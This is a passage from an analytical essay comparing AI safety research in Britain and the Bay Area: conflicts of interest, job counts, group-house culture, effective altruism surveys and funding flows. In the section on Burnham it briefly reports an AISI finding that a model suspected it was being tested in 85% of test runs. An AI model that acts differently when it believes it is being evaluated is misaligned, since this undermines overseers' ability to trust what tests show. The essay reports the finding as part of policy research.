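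The Byline Times article (2023) gave Christiano, a taskforce member, as an example. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. At the time he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which the British government had chosen as a partner for its AI summit.

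Open Philanthropy itself had disclosed the shared house when it published the grant. The science department didn't respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the taskforce and now chairs AISI, had been an early backer of Anthropic. He told the New York Times that he sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive" but right.

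The reporting establishes who knew whom, which matters for conflicts of interest. It is weaker evidence of influence, because showing influence would require identifying a decision that ministers would otherwise have made differently. Sunak's recollection suggests that AI companies influenced him more directly. He traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that progress had surprised even them. Two of those three companies are in San Francisco. Sunak's answer was that firms "can't be left to mark their own homework", so he listened to their warning but did not accept that they should police the danger themselves.

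Similar people were advising the American government. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found several new AI policy groups there, most of them linked to effective altruism. But AISI receives £66 million a year (roughly $88 million), while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two governments responded very differently to similar warnings, but that is not a difference between the communities of researchers.

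People also leave Whitehall for Californian companies. Matt Clifford, who advised the British government on AI, has since joined Anthropic. The openDemocracy opinion piece *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* presents this as typical of a British technology scene that would move to Silicon Valley for enough money.

### Counting the jobs

The best available head count is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). Stephen McAleese searched for AI safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time posts each had. His estimate was about 600 technical posts and 500 non-technical ones worldwide. The non-technical table includes campaigning, forecasting and general research as well as governance, so any governance share calculated from it will be too high.

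McAleese gives no locations, so the figures below are based on each organisation's main office. They exclude organisations that have closed, work mostly remotely, or are hard to assign to one place, such as Apart Research, Timaeus and PauseAI.

- Britain, technical: AISI 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, Conjecture 10, LISA 10, Geodesic 4, Aligned AI 2, Formation Research 2, ARIA 1. Total 128.
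- Britain, non-technical: Centre for the Governance of AI 40, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, AISI 25, Ada Lovelace Institute 15, Google DeepMind 10, ControlAI 10, Forethought 8, Centre for Long-Term Resilience 5, Center on Long-Term Risk 5, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk 3. Total 146.
- Bay Area, technical: Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Constellation 18, OpenAI 15, FAR 15, Transluce 15, Redwood 10, Russell's centre 10, Jacob Steinhardt's group 9, Palisade 6, Center for AI Safety 5, Dawn Song's group 5, Meta 5, Tilde 5, Alignment Research Center 4, Guide Labs 4, Truthful AI 3, Virtue AI 3, Softmax 3. Total 275.
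- Bay Area, non-technical: AI Objectives Institute 16, Open Philanthropy 15, OpenAI 10, MIRI 5, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI 5, Center for AI Safety 5, AI Futures Project 5, AI Impacts 3, AI Lab Watch 1. Total 65.
- Washington: one technical group, at George Washington University, with 3 posts. Non-technical: Center for Security and Emerging Technology 20, the American government's institute 10, Encode 7, AI Policy Institute 1. Total 38.

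Dividing non-technical posts by all posts gives 146 ÷ 274 for Britain and 65 ÷ 340 for the Bay Area.

| Place | Technical posts | Non-technical posts | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 128 | 146 | 53% |
| Bay Area | 275 | 65 | 19% |
| Bay Area and Washington | 278 | 103 | 27% |

This difference is big, and it stays almost as wide when only the organisations McAleese labels "governance" count as governance, at 35% for Britain and 3% for the Bay Area. His labels are rough, however. He labels the Center for Security and Emerging Technology "research", though it exists largely to inform American policymakers.

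Several doubtful entries matter more. AISI appears in both tables, with twice as many technical positions as governance ones, so leaving it out raises the British governance share to 61%. If AISI has 100 technical staff, as its website suggests, the share falls to 45%. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre commented on McAleese's post that perhaps a quarter of the Centre's 25 positions were relevant, and expected something similar of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Applying that correction to both, along with the figure of 100 for AISI, lowers the share to 39%. The British total excludes David Krueger's group, which McAleese lists under Cambridge with 15 positions, because Krueger has moved to Montreal.

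The figures for company teams are also imperfect. Google DeepMind is counted as entirely British, although some of its safety staff work in California. Anthropic is recorded as having 40 technical posts and no governance posts, which can't be right because it has a policy team. Giving Anthropic 10 governance posts, the same as OpenAI, and adding the forecasting group Epoch AI (25 posts, mostly non-technical, with staff in many places) raises the Bay Area's share to 25%. The corrections that most favour the sceptic still leave a gap of 14 percentage points between Britain and the Bay Area.

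The gap between Britain and the United States as a whole is less certain. London is both Britain's capital and its main technology centre, while the United States splits those roles between Washington and the Bay Area. With the same corrections, those two areas together reach 32%, against 39% for Britain. About 50 more governance posts in Washington would close the gap. McAleese's table could quite plausibly be missing that many, because it omits both RAND, a large policy research organisation with an office just outside Washington, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

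Governance work seems to cluster in capitals. McAleese lists 50 governance posts and no technical ones at the European AI Office in Brussels. But nearness to government can't explain why 36 of the 42 posts that the British count places in Oxford and Cambridge (86%) are non-technical, compared with 47% in London. Most of those 36 are at the Leverhulme Centre, a university department with interests much wider than AI safety, so they probably have more to do with academic philosophy than with government.

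In the earlier example, 30% of governance staff and 70% of technical staff in both places accept some claim about AI risk. If we replace the example's invented job mix with the uncorrected figures, 49% of staff in Britain and 62% in the Bay Area would accept the claim.

### Burnham's call for human control

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham wants the G20 to agree to them as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency.

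Burnham credited conversations with AISI and the heads of AI laboratories for his warning that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. He also had the institute publish a letter it had sent him the day before. The letter warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish the proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, which gives it more influence over the details than an outside adviser normally has.

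The letter's authorship and evidence fit a local specialism better than a separate culture. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote it (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). De Zoete, the institute's director since August, is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser, and Burnikell had spent about a decade in government departments (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Their case depended partly on figures from San Francisco, such as Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But AISI also had its own results. In 85% of the institute's test runs, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being examined.

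The letter can't have given Burnham the idea of an international agreement, though. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, describes him as committing to major safeguards after he received it, but he had announced his G20 plan two months earlier. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the plan on September 22. At the United Nations that month, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. AISI may have advised him privately before then. Anthropic also issued a public warning about AI in September, so the original push could have come from Britain or the United States, or from Burnham's own sense of what a G20 host could achieve. AISI's influence is clearest in November, when Burnham put the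 warning about self-improving AI at the centre of the plan.

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, treated the matter as diplomacy. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, agreed that Britain could use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but thought it would need the support of the United States and China. That will be hard, since President Trump had told the same United Nations meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. In September, Krasodomski's *Is AI really getting out of control?* had argued for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench American laboratories or worsen the rivalry with China.

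British researchers wrote this response, but it builds more on Chatham House's own work on international relations than on anything from AISI or Oxford. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues had already examined how a crisis might push countries to coordinate in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026). Krasodomski's suspicion of American companies is harder to imagine in a Berkeley group whose friends work at them, but it might be just as common among foreign policy researchers in Paris or Delhi.

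## Rationalist social life, group houses and beliefs about AI risk

Many AI safety researchers in Berkeley share houses, work lunches and parties with other people in their field. People who think Berkeley has its own outlook on AI risk often trace it to this overlap between work and social life, and to the rationalist community, which organised much of it. Several people who have lived or worked there support that explanation. But Britain has more shared offices and houses than comparisons with Berkeley usually suggest, and surveys of effective altruists don't show the British taking AI less seriously than Americans do.

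### Where Berkeley's researchers live and work

In *PSA*, a LessWrong post, a former San Francisco resident explains that the rationalist community is in Berkeley and Oakland, and that San Francisco loses members to them as more distant cities do. The 45-minute train ride keeps people apart, so some put up with awful commutes to live near their friends. One commenter who had lived in all three cities thought joining a group house was the best way into the community. Group houses are homes shared by members of one community, who often work in the same field. After moving to San Francisco, the commenter met new rationalists much less often. Another commenter praised Berkeley's rationalist choir and the songs that everyone there knows, but admitted that it was easy to end up spending time only with rationalists.

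Rents are another reason to share. According to a 2022 guide for newcomers, a room near the main offices cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month. The guide described houses of three to nine people, two of which held monthly dinners for effective altruists. A shared home can also connect a researcher with a funder, as when Christiano lived with Karnofsky while Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk. About 500 to 600 people used it, including guests and people who came for parties, before Lightcone closed it in March 2023, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley that opened the same year. Lighthaven has hosted the MATS programme and the conferences Manifest and LessOnline, according to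 a short LessWrong entry by Philippon. Lightcone counted more than 35 programmes and large events there in one year. In its appeal for 2026, it told donors that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The organisers of *EAGxBerkeley 2026*, an effective altruism conference for about 500 people, later chose Lighthaven as their venue for August.

Constellation, the shared office mentioned earlier, is larger. Over 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations use it each week, according to its 2026 job advert *Program Coordinator (UX)*. FAR.Labs, a nearby office run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, had more than 40 users in 2025, according to another advert, *Co-working Space Manager*. FAR.Labs serves lunch and dinner every day, so a researcher who also lives in a group house could go weeks without eating with anyone outside the field.

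### How living and working together could change opinions

People who discuss AI risk every day hear the same arguments many times and can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose five housemates all think AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but four of them took the number from the fifth over dinner. To a newcomer, this will probably feel like five independent opinions, even though it is only one.

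A researcher who had made work trips to the Bay Area, each lasting up to about six weeks, reported that at nearly every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office as the researcher, and at any moment more than a quarter of those present were talking about AI or effective altruism. The researcher had done similar work in Oxford, Boston and Washington and hadn't found this in any of them. The researcher acknowledged that somebody on a short work trip is bound to meet a lot of colleagues, but few other accounts compare Berkeley with a British city from experience of working in both.

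Being in Berkeley also gives people access to research before publication. Marius Hobbhahn, now at Apollo Research, spent about ten days in Berkeley and San Francisco in 2022. He loved the density of safety researchers and the conversations over lunch, and found that what he had learned online was three to six months behind the research people were doing. He advised anyone interested in alignment who lived elsewhere to visit from time to time. If Britain were an outpost of Berkeley, one would expect such a lag. But this was one visitor's impression, from before AISI or Apollo existed, and Hobbhahn thought the lag mattered little because the relevant people were well connected. Hearing about results early also makes people better informed, so Berkeley's researchers could become more worried because of what they learn, without any social pressure.

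Friends also help each other find work. In February 2023 another visitor went to Berkeley to ask people what they found difficult to say there. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, most of them involved in AI alignment, talked more casually with about 30, and published short accounts that gave people Shakespearean names. "Valentine" ran into an established professional, got an invitation to an after-hours office party, and met prominent researchers there whose ideas might help his work. "Taurus" had doubts about Google's investment in Anthropic but didn't share them with his friends at the company. He worried they would wonder whose side he was on, and he thought he might apply for a job there.

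If enough people behave like Taurus, a group will look more united than it is. Suppose ten people are at dinner and four of them doubt that an AI catastrophe is likely. If three of those four keep quiet, a newcomer hears six people on one side and one on the other, so a 60% majority looks like an 86% majority.

The visitor describes several people who kept quiet. "Hamlet" avoided questions that might make him look stupid. "William" rejected the transhumanist future that he thought most people around him wanted, but didn't want to start an argument that would distract them from more urgent dangers. "Adrian" liked to talk about consciousness and moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. He mostly stopped after getting strange looks at parties, and he rewrote his LessWrong posts to hide how he had arrived at his ideas. He might have been happier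 in Oxford, where Parfit spent much of his later career defending moral realism.

These accounts are anecdotes, and the visitor chose some of them because they were surprising. Before publication, the visitor checked whether people still stood by what they had said. People had weakened or withdrawn their support for 9 of the 23 accounts, including 5 of the 6 about holding back opinions at work. Their fears may have been exaggerated, or they may have become more secure in their careers by then. Without similar interviews in London, nobody can tell whether people there speak more freely.

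Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, made some of the same complaints from inside the community. In messages included in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment and felt they thought better after leaving, though Habryka didn't know whether the quality of their work bore this out. The messages also describe pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the office, which Habryka gave in to and regretted. Influential people had asked Habryka to delete LessWrong posts, or act against the people who wrote them, over topics such as whether OpenAI took alignment seriously.

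Habryka was explaining why Lightcone should close the office, so the complaints came first, and he admitted in the same messages that some of them might come from a dislike of how professional the field had become. A colleague wrote that few new projects came out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. This weakens the idea that a shared office changes people very much.

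People who move to Berkeley may also be worried about AI before they arrive. "Romeo", a recent graduate in the 2023 accounts, had evidently taken the end of the world seriously for years before he came for a training programme and felt he was finally among people who did too. Researchers would have to ask the same people for their views before and after the move to separate the effect of living there from the choice to move there.

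Beliefs about AI risk can spread without group houses. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, said on a podcast that a research institute in Beijing had shown him a list of much the same risks as a LessWrong post would contain. He didn't know how much LessWrong had influenced the list. But if the list could reach Beijing through papers and meetings, it could certainly reach London that way.

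### Britain's shared offices and houses

The nearest British equivalent to Constellation is Trajan House, an office in central Oxford that opened in 2021. According to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*, the university at first leased about half of the building for FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, and the Centre for Effective Altruism leased the rest. So Oxford's longtermist philosophers worked alongside staff of the movement that was spreading their ideas. The Centre for the Governance of AI has also had offices there.

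Both university institutes have closed, but the building is still in use. *Trajan House current goals and updates*, written by the project's manager, names the Centre for Effective Altruism and Forethought as the main tenants. The Centre took over the management in August 2025. People from Coefficient Giving and the careers site 80,000 Hours also work there, so researchers in Oxford can have lunch with a funder, much as they can in Berkeley. The manager hoped to find three to five more organisations to fill the space, and advertised Oxford's tradition of "focus over pace". Although the phrase is promotional, it suggests that people in Oxford see their way of working as slower and more deliberate than other people's.

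Oxford also had a venue similar to Lighthaven for a while. The charity Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside the city, in April 2022 to host events, with £17 million from what is now Coefficient Giving. According to *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, the charity's board later decided to close the project and sell the house after hearing from the main donors. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported the sale in February. Britain's lack of a large residential venue is therefore recent, and is due more to the donors and the board than to any British dislike of living and working together.

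Britain does have a group house for the field. CEEALAR, often called the EA Hotel, houses 15 to 20 people at a time in Blackpool while they work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future. Residents take turns cooking vegan dinners and pay between nothing and £900 a month. It hosted 60 grantees in 2023, according to *Celebrating 2023*. It was short of money by the end of that year, but is still taking applications. The volunteers who run AISafety.com, a directory of resources for people entering the field, arranged to hold a four-day event there in September 2026, with free beds and meals.

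Residents in Blackpool must have at least as much daily contact with each other as people in a Berkeley group house. They can pick up the community's arguments over dinner, but London is about four hours away, so they are unlikely to meet a future employer in the neighbourhood. A first stay lasts up to six weeks and nobody can remain for more than a year, whereas people in Berkeley may live near the same colleagues for a decade. Blackpool shows that Britain has such houses, but not that they matter as much there as in Berkeley.

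In 2023, a visitor from the Bay Area thought London had few rationalists for its size, which was surprising because plenty of Londoners read LessWrong and the city's effective altruists were active. London had rationalist meetups, but they felt different, and newcomers couldn't count on an invitation to something interesting every week, as they could in Berkeley. The visitor wondered whether Berkeley had a head start, whether Britain lacked an organisation like Lightcone, or whether British people were less weird.

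Berkeley's head start could explain a lot, though the ideas did not reach London late, since Oxford helped to launch LessWrong. A commenter on the newcomers' guide pointed out that GiveWell, which recommends charities, began in New York, and that MIRI also started outside the Bay Area. The commenter said both moved there to be closer to their funders, and called this "funders' effects". If that is right, Berkeley's social life developed where it did because funders were nearby.

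Lightcone's events surely help too, but Berkeley had its group houses before Lighthaven opened. A commenter on *PSA* named Berlin as Europe's rationalist hub, and another asked whether its community was really bigger than London's. Berlin has far fewer AI safety jobs than London, so if rationalists do prefer it, their social life and the field's jobs can be in different cities, which rarely happens around Berkeley.

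London's AI safety researchers share an office, LISA, and many of them know each other through effective altruism, but London seems to lack the rationalist scene that surrounds the work in Berkeley. Researchers in London are more likely than those in Berkeley to spend their evenings with people who don't work on AI, although the evidence for this is a handful of impressions.

### Distrust of "Bay-Area EA" at a London conference

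Stronger evidence of a split might come from EA Global London, one of the movement's main conferences. After the 2024 conference, one attendee wrote that the people he had talked to seemed to share a distrust of "Bay-Area EA" and to hold different beliefs from it. Many thought AI safety work was valuable but not overwhelmingly more important than everything else, and almost nobody he met held extreme views about AI doom. People were also uneasy about how much community-building money went to longtermism and AI safety. He suspected that people in the Bay Area weren't interested in what the rest of the movement thought, partly because LessOnline took place in Berkeley on the same weekend.

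He warned that he had strong opinions and that like-minded people had probably sought him out. Of the 1,357 attendees whose country appears in the conference app's list, 608 came from Britain and 196 from the United States. Since 55% came from outside Britain, the people who expressed distrust to him could just as easily have been German or Dutch. Another commenter said EA Global London focused more on near-term causes than the movement's other main conferences. If so, its attendees, wherever they lived, would care less about AI than most effective altruists.

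Habryka replied that the clash of dates was about 90% coincidence. MATS and Manifest, which were paying Lightcone hundreds of thousands of dollars, had largely determined when LessOnline could happen, and Habryka guessed that only 30 to 40 people really had to choose between the two conferences. Habryka also thought that most efforts to build the EA community were harmful and wished, though with very little confidence, that the community would disband. Habryka therefore did not want "Bay-Area EA" to grow, although a Londoner might have taken the head of Lightcone for one of its leaders. At least some of the disagreement was between effective altruists and rationalists, and both groups are well represented in the Bay Area.

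Another reply was that the attendee had conflated how likely AI is to cause human extinction with whether to prioritise working on it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may feel far removed from the doomers in Berkeley, but even 1% means 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to put AI first. A London researcher and a Berkeley researcher could disagree sharply about the probability and still choose the same job.

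### What the surveys of effective altruists found

In the 2017 EA Survey, a regular online questionnaire for people in the effective altruism movement, 62% of Bay Area respondents rated AI as the top priority or near the top, compared with 44% of respondents elsewhere. Bay Area respondents made up 3.7% of the sample but 9.6% of the 237 people who put AI first.

The Bay Area sample was small, however. The 601 people who put global poverty first made up 41% of the answers, so about 1,470 people answered, and the 3.7% from the Bay Area were about 54 people. Roughly 23 of them, or 42%, put AI first, compared with 15% of everybody else. With a group that size, the 18-point gap between 62% and 44% would appear by chance in a little less than one in a hundred surveys. That is good evidence of a real difference, but much weaker than the survey team's reported odds of less than one in 100,000, which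 are hard to reconcile with the team's own percentages.

By 2024 about 70% of all respondents rated AI as a top or near-top priority, more than the Bay Area's 62% in 2017. The share who put it in the top category was 35%, still below the Bay Area's 42%. This fits the idea that new concerns appear in the Bay Area first and reach other places later. But people everywhere had also seen ChatGPT by then, and the survey team found that support for work on AI had risen steadily since the question was first asked. Effective altruists in London may have changed their minds because AI improved, rather than because Berkeley influenced them.

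In its published discussion of the 2024 ratings, the survey team compares countries and regions, not cities. British respondents rated AI risk somewhat higher than American respondents did, and they leaned further towards longtermist causes and away from near-term ones such as global health. The difference in that lean was about 0.18 points, while the typical spread within each country was about one point. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen British respondent would lean further towards longtermism than a randomly chosen American one about 55% of the time. The team called the difference small.

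It may not have much to do with Britain, either. The most committed effective altruists rate AI highest, and 41% of British respondents, including 72% of those in Oxford, described themselves as highly engaged, compared with 24% of Americans. A separate analysis of the 2024 data left country out of its calculations because a few places, such as India and the Philippines, produced most of the apparent effect, and the United States looked much like most other countries.

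Bay Area respondents could still differ from other Americans without moving the American average much. The Bay Area had 5.7% of all respondents and the United States had 34.4%, so only about one American respondent in six lived there. If, hypothetically, 85% of Bay Area respondents and 62% of other Americans gave AI a high rating, the American figure would be 66%, only four points above the figure for other Americans. The 2024 results are therefore evidence against the idea that Britain is more relaxed about AI risk, but they don't show that Bay Area respondents no longer rate AI higher than others do.

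All of this is about effective altruists, who are a different group from AI safety researchers. The respondents include students, donors, and people who work on malaria or animal welfare, while many safety researchers have never filled in an EA survey. The question is also little use for comparing the researchers who have. Nearly everyone who works on AI safety presumably thinks it is important, so researchers in London and Berkeley would both score close to 100% even if they disagreed about everything else. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders covers a more relevant population.

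### How rationalist is Berkeley's safety research?

The contrast depends on Berkeley's safety researchers being rationalists, or at least living among them. A researcher funded by Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI questioned this in 2018, replying to a donor who disliked the Bay Area's culture. The researcher guessed that only around half of the centre's staff had any involvement in effective altruism or the rationalist community, and thought Berkeley's real advantage was being close to a major centre of AI research. The researcher counted London as another such centre.

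If the insider's guess was even roughly right, somebody could have worked in one of Berkeley's best-known safety groups in 2018 and had little to do with the group houses. But one person's guess from eight years ago is weak evidence, and a university centre that recruits doctoral students through the normal academic route is probably less rationalist than MIRI or Lightcone.

Later evidence suggests that the rationalists' share has shrunk. The 2022 newcomers' guide described the users of Lightcone's office, which rationalists ran, as alignment researchers, longtermist organisers and "some rationalists". The same year, Habryka complained that effective altruism's aggressive recruitment had displaced much of the local rationalist community, and that people now felt they needed advanced machine learning skills to contribute. The colleague who announced the office's closure saw more careerists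 who had come for an interesting and well-paid job. Both regretted these changes, so they may have exaggerated them, but they had watched hundreds of people come through their office.

Constellation's current staff list fits this picture. Its managers include people from Tesla, management consulting and civil rights law. Of the eight people who run its research programmes, four previously worked for or with British organisations, including AISI, FHI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a fifth built up the London branch of MATS. We can't tell from job histories who socialises with rationalists, and these staff organise research rather than do it. Even so, a researcher who arrives at Constellation today may well be introduced to Berkeley by someone who learned about AI safety in Britain.

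## Shared funders and British public money

The same few donors pay the salaries of many AI safety researchers in Britain and Berkeley. Coefficient Giving, in San Francisco, supports groups in both places. So does the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Since 2023 the British government has also funded AI safety research on a large scale, which should make it easier for British researchers to ignore what Californian funders want.

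### How a funder passes on its priorities

A funder can influence researchers before giving them any money. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund called for 2026 applications, it published Tallinn's guidance on what to support and estimated that $20 million to $40 million would be available. Applicants who read such guidance will put forward whichever of their projects fits it best. After a few rounds, they may stop proposing work they expect the funder to dislike, even if the funder would have funded it. Academic funders had much the same effect on FHI in its early years, when its researchers wrote papers on less relevant topics to bring in funding.

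SFF's grants also depend on its choice of advisers. It asks outside assessors, whom it calls recommenders, to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender, software turns the estimates into grants, and Tallinn can adjust the results. The main panel had six recommenders in 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The four who agreed to be named were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, the podcaster Nathan Labenz, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge.

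That panel accounted for $527,000 of the $565,000 that SFF recommended for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, so the leaders of a Berkeley institute helped decide a London think tank's funding. But the panel also recommended $1.2 million for Lightcone, so a Cambridge academic had some say in funding a Berkeley organization.

Groups that hope for another grant also have reason to care what the funder thought of them last time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave FHI £1.62 million. In its published reasons for the grant, the funder worried that FHI's technical proficiency in machine learning was "somewhat limited", but was pleased that some recent recruits had a background in it (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It planned to ask later whom FHI had hired and how its collaborations with AI companies were going. FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so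 they almost certainly noticed the hint that the funder would welcome more machine learning researchers.

### Telling influence from agreement

Groups that share a funder can still choose their own work. Much of the philanthropic money in Britain is for general support, which a group can spend as it likes. Open Philanthropy lists $13.0 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), about 77% of it for general support. A funder that wanted to dictate topics would presumably have attached more conditions.

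A funder could shape the field by choosing whom to support, even if its grants are unrestricted. Suppose ten groups think the main danger from AI is loss of control and ten think it is misuse by people. A funder that holds the first view supports eight of the first ten groups and two of the others, and the remaining ten shut down. The share of groups that agree with the funder has risen from 50% to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind or followed an order.

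Rejected applications and early drafts might show whether the researchers or the funder first suggested a topic, which lists of successful grants can't. Changes in a funder's priorities could also provide evidence. If its grantees in London and Berkeley changed course soon afterwards, while groups with other money did not, the funder was probably setting the agenda. The Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, which began with £10 million from a British charity, would be a useful comparison. If all the groups changed course at once, a new AI model would be a more likely explanation.

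FHI is the closest thing to a test. In 2017 its income was about £1 million, mostly from academic grants. Open Philanthropy's gift was more than one and a half times that, although £1 million of it was for reserves. A year later Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million over three years. It eventually committed $12.3 million, or about $4.1 million a year, which is more than three times FHI's 2017 income. The largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity and the governance programme that later became GovAI.

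The funder had already called biosecurity expertise "a key staffing need" and paid FHI to hire a specialist. This looks like agenda-setting, though FHI may have asked for the specialist itself. The governance grants are more of a problem for the view that governance is a British speciality. The funder, based in San Francisco, paid for much of the growth in governance research at Oxford, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. It evidently wanted more governance research in both countries.

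### What British groups have received

The main grants to five British groups that are still operating are these:

- GovAI: the $13.0 million from Open Philanthropy came in ten grants between 2020 and February 2025. SFF recommended another $756,000 in 2025, but $696,000 of that was a promise to match other people's donations.
- Centre for Long-Term Resilience: Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors. SFF had already given it more than $2.8 million by June 2022, before the $565,000 in 2025.
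- Apollo Research: Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records $1.5 million in start-up money. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2024) adds $2.2 million for general support. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long been the main source of Open Philanthropy's money.
- LISA: Open Philanthropy gave $237,000 in November 2023, and Open Philanthropy also gave $821,000 over two years for the shared office. Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2024) records a further $739,000, and Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) another $1.6 million. The four grants come to $3.4 million.
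- Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, at the University of Oxford: Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $5.4 million, and SFF recommended $311,000 in 2025.

Open Philanthropy gave these five groups about $31 million, excluding the matching money. It also funded smaller British projects, including AI governance work at the Tony Blair Institute ($636,000) and the London fellowship LASR Labs (£230,010).

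British AI safety groups depend on SFF but receive a small share of its grants. In 2025 it recommended $2.7 million for six well-known British groups (GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Oxford Martin initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk). That was 8% of the round, and slightly less than MIRI and Lightcone received together.

The share of a group's income that these grants make up is harder to work out. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its spending almost doubled in 2025 to $11.9 million. The two grants that Open Philanthropy made that February would cover 29% of this, and SFF's would cover 6% if other donors met the matching terms. GovAI names Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview Philanthropy as funders but doesn't break down its income. A grant made in one year may also pay for work in the next, so GovAI's dependence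 on Coefficient Giving could be well above or below 29%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, depends even more clearly on donors. The Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* shows 2024 income of £2.31 million, 98% of it from donations, and no government money. The charity lists Coefficient Giving and SFF among its funders. SFF's $200,000 in 2025 equaled about 7% of the charity's 2024 income.

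Some British groups receive their money through Berkeley. Open Philanthropy sent GovAI's 2020 grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers with money and administration. SFF used the same charity for the $719,000 it recommended for the Oxford China Policy Lab. The arrangement probably has more to do with university paperwork than with who chooses the research, since one small grant to FHI once took 308 emails.

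GovAI has turned towards America. In 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London, ran its first fellowship in Washington and increased its research for American policymakers. It also planned to open a Washington office in 2026, and it describes its British arm as a subsidiary. Washington has more power over the leading AI companies than London does, which would be reason enough for the shift without any pressure from an American funder.

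The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund that mostly supports individuals, is a much smaller donor. The 2026 history mentioned earlier puts its total grants to the field at $6.4 million worldwide, compared with $177 million from Open Philanthropy and $144 million from SFF.

### How much the British government has spent

The same history counts about $764 million in itemised grants from 2005 to June 2026. It attributes $159 million to AISI and $74 million to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The two bodies account for 31% of the total, compared with 42% for Open Philanthropy and SFF together. The history concludes that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023.

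The $159 million figure for AISI is far too high for a comparison of who funds outside researchers. It combines the £100 million budget of the taskforce that became AISI with the £27 million Alignment Project, but AISI spends most of its budget on its own staff and testing. Its grants come to about £31 million, including the Alignment Project and about £4 million for 20 projects on what the institute calls systemic safety. At the history's exchange rate, that is $39 million, a quarter of the history's figure. ARIA's $74 million is the announced £59 million budget of its Safeguarded AI programme, so it may include money that nobody has received yet.

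Not all of the Alignment Project's £27 million is public money. *The Alignment Project*, on the UK government's grants website, described the fund at its launch in 2025 as worth £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, as well as public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

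The first 60 awards went to projects in eight countries. The government didn't publish a breakdown by country, but if Britain is one of the eight, at least seven projects are abroad, and probably many more. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. One winner was LawZero, the Canadian nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the project's advisory board.

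### Who chooses the topics

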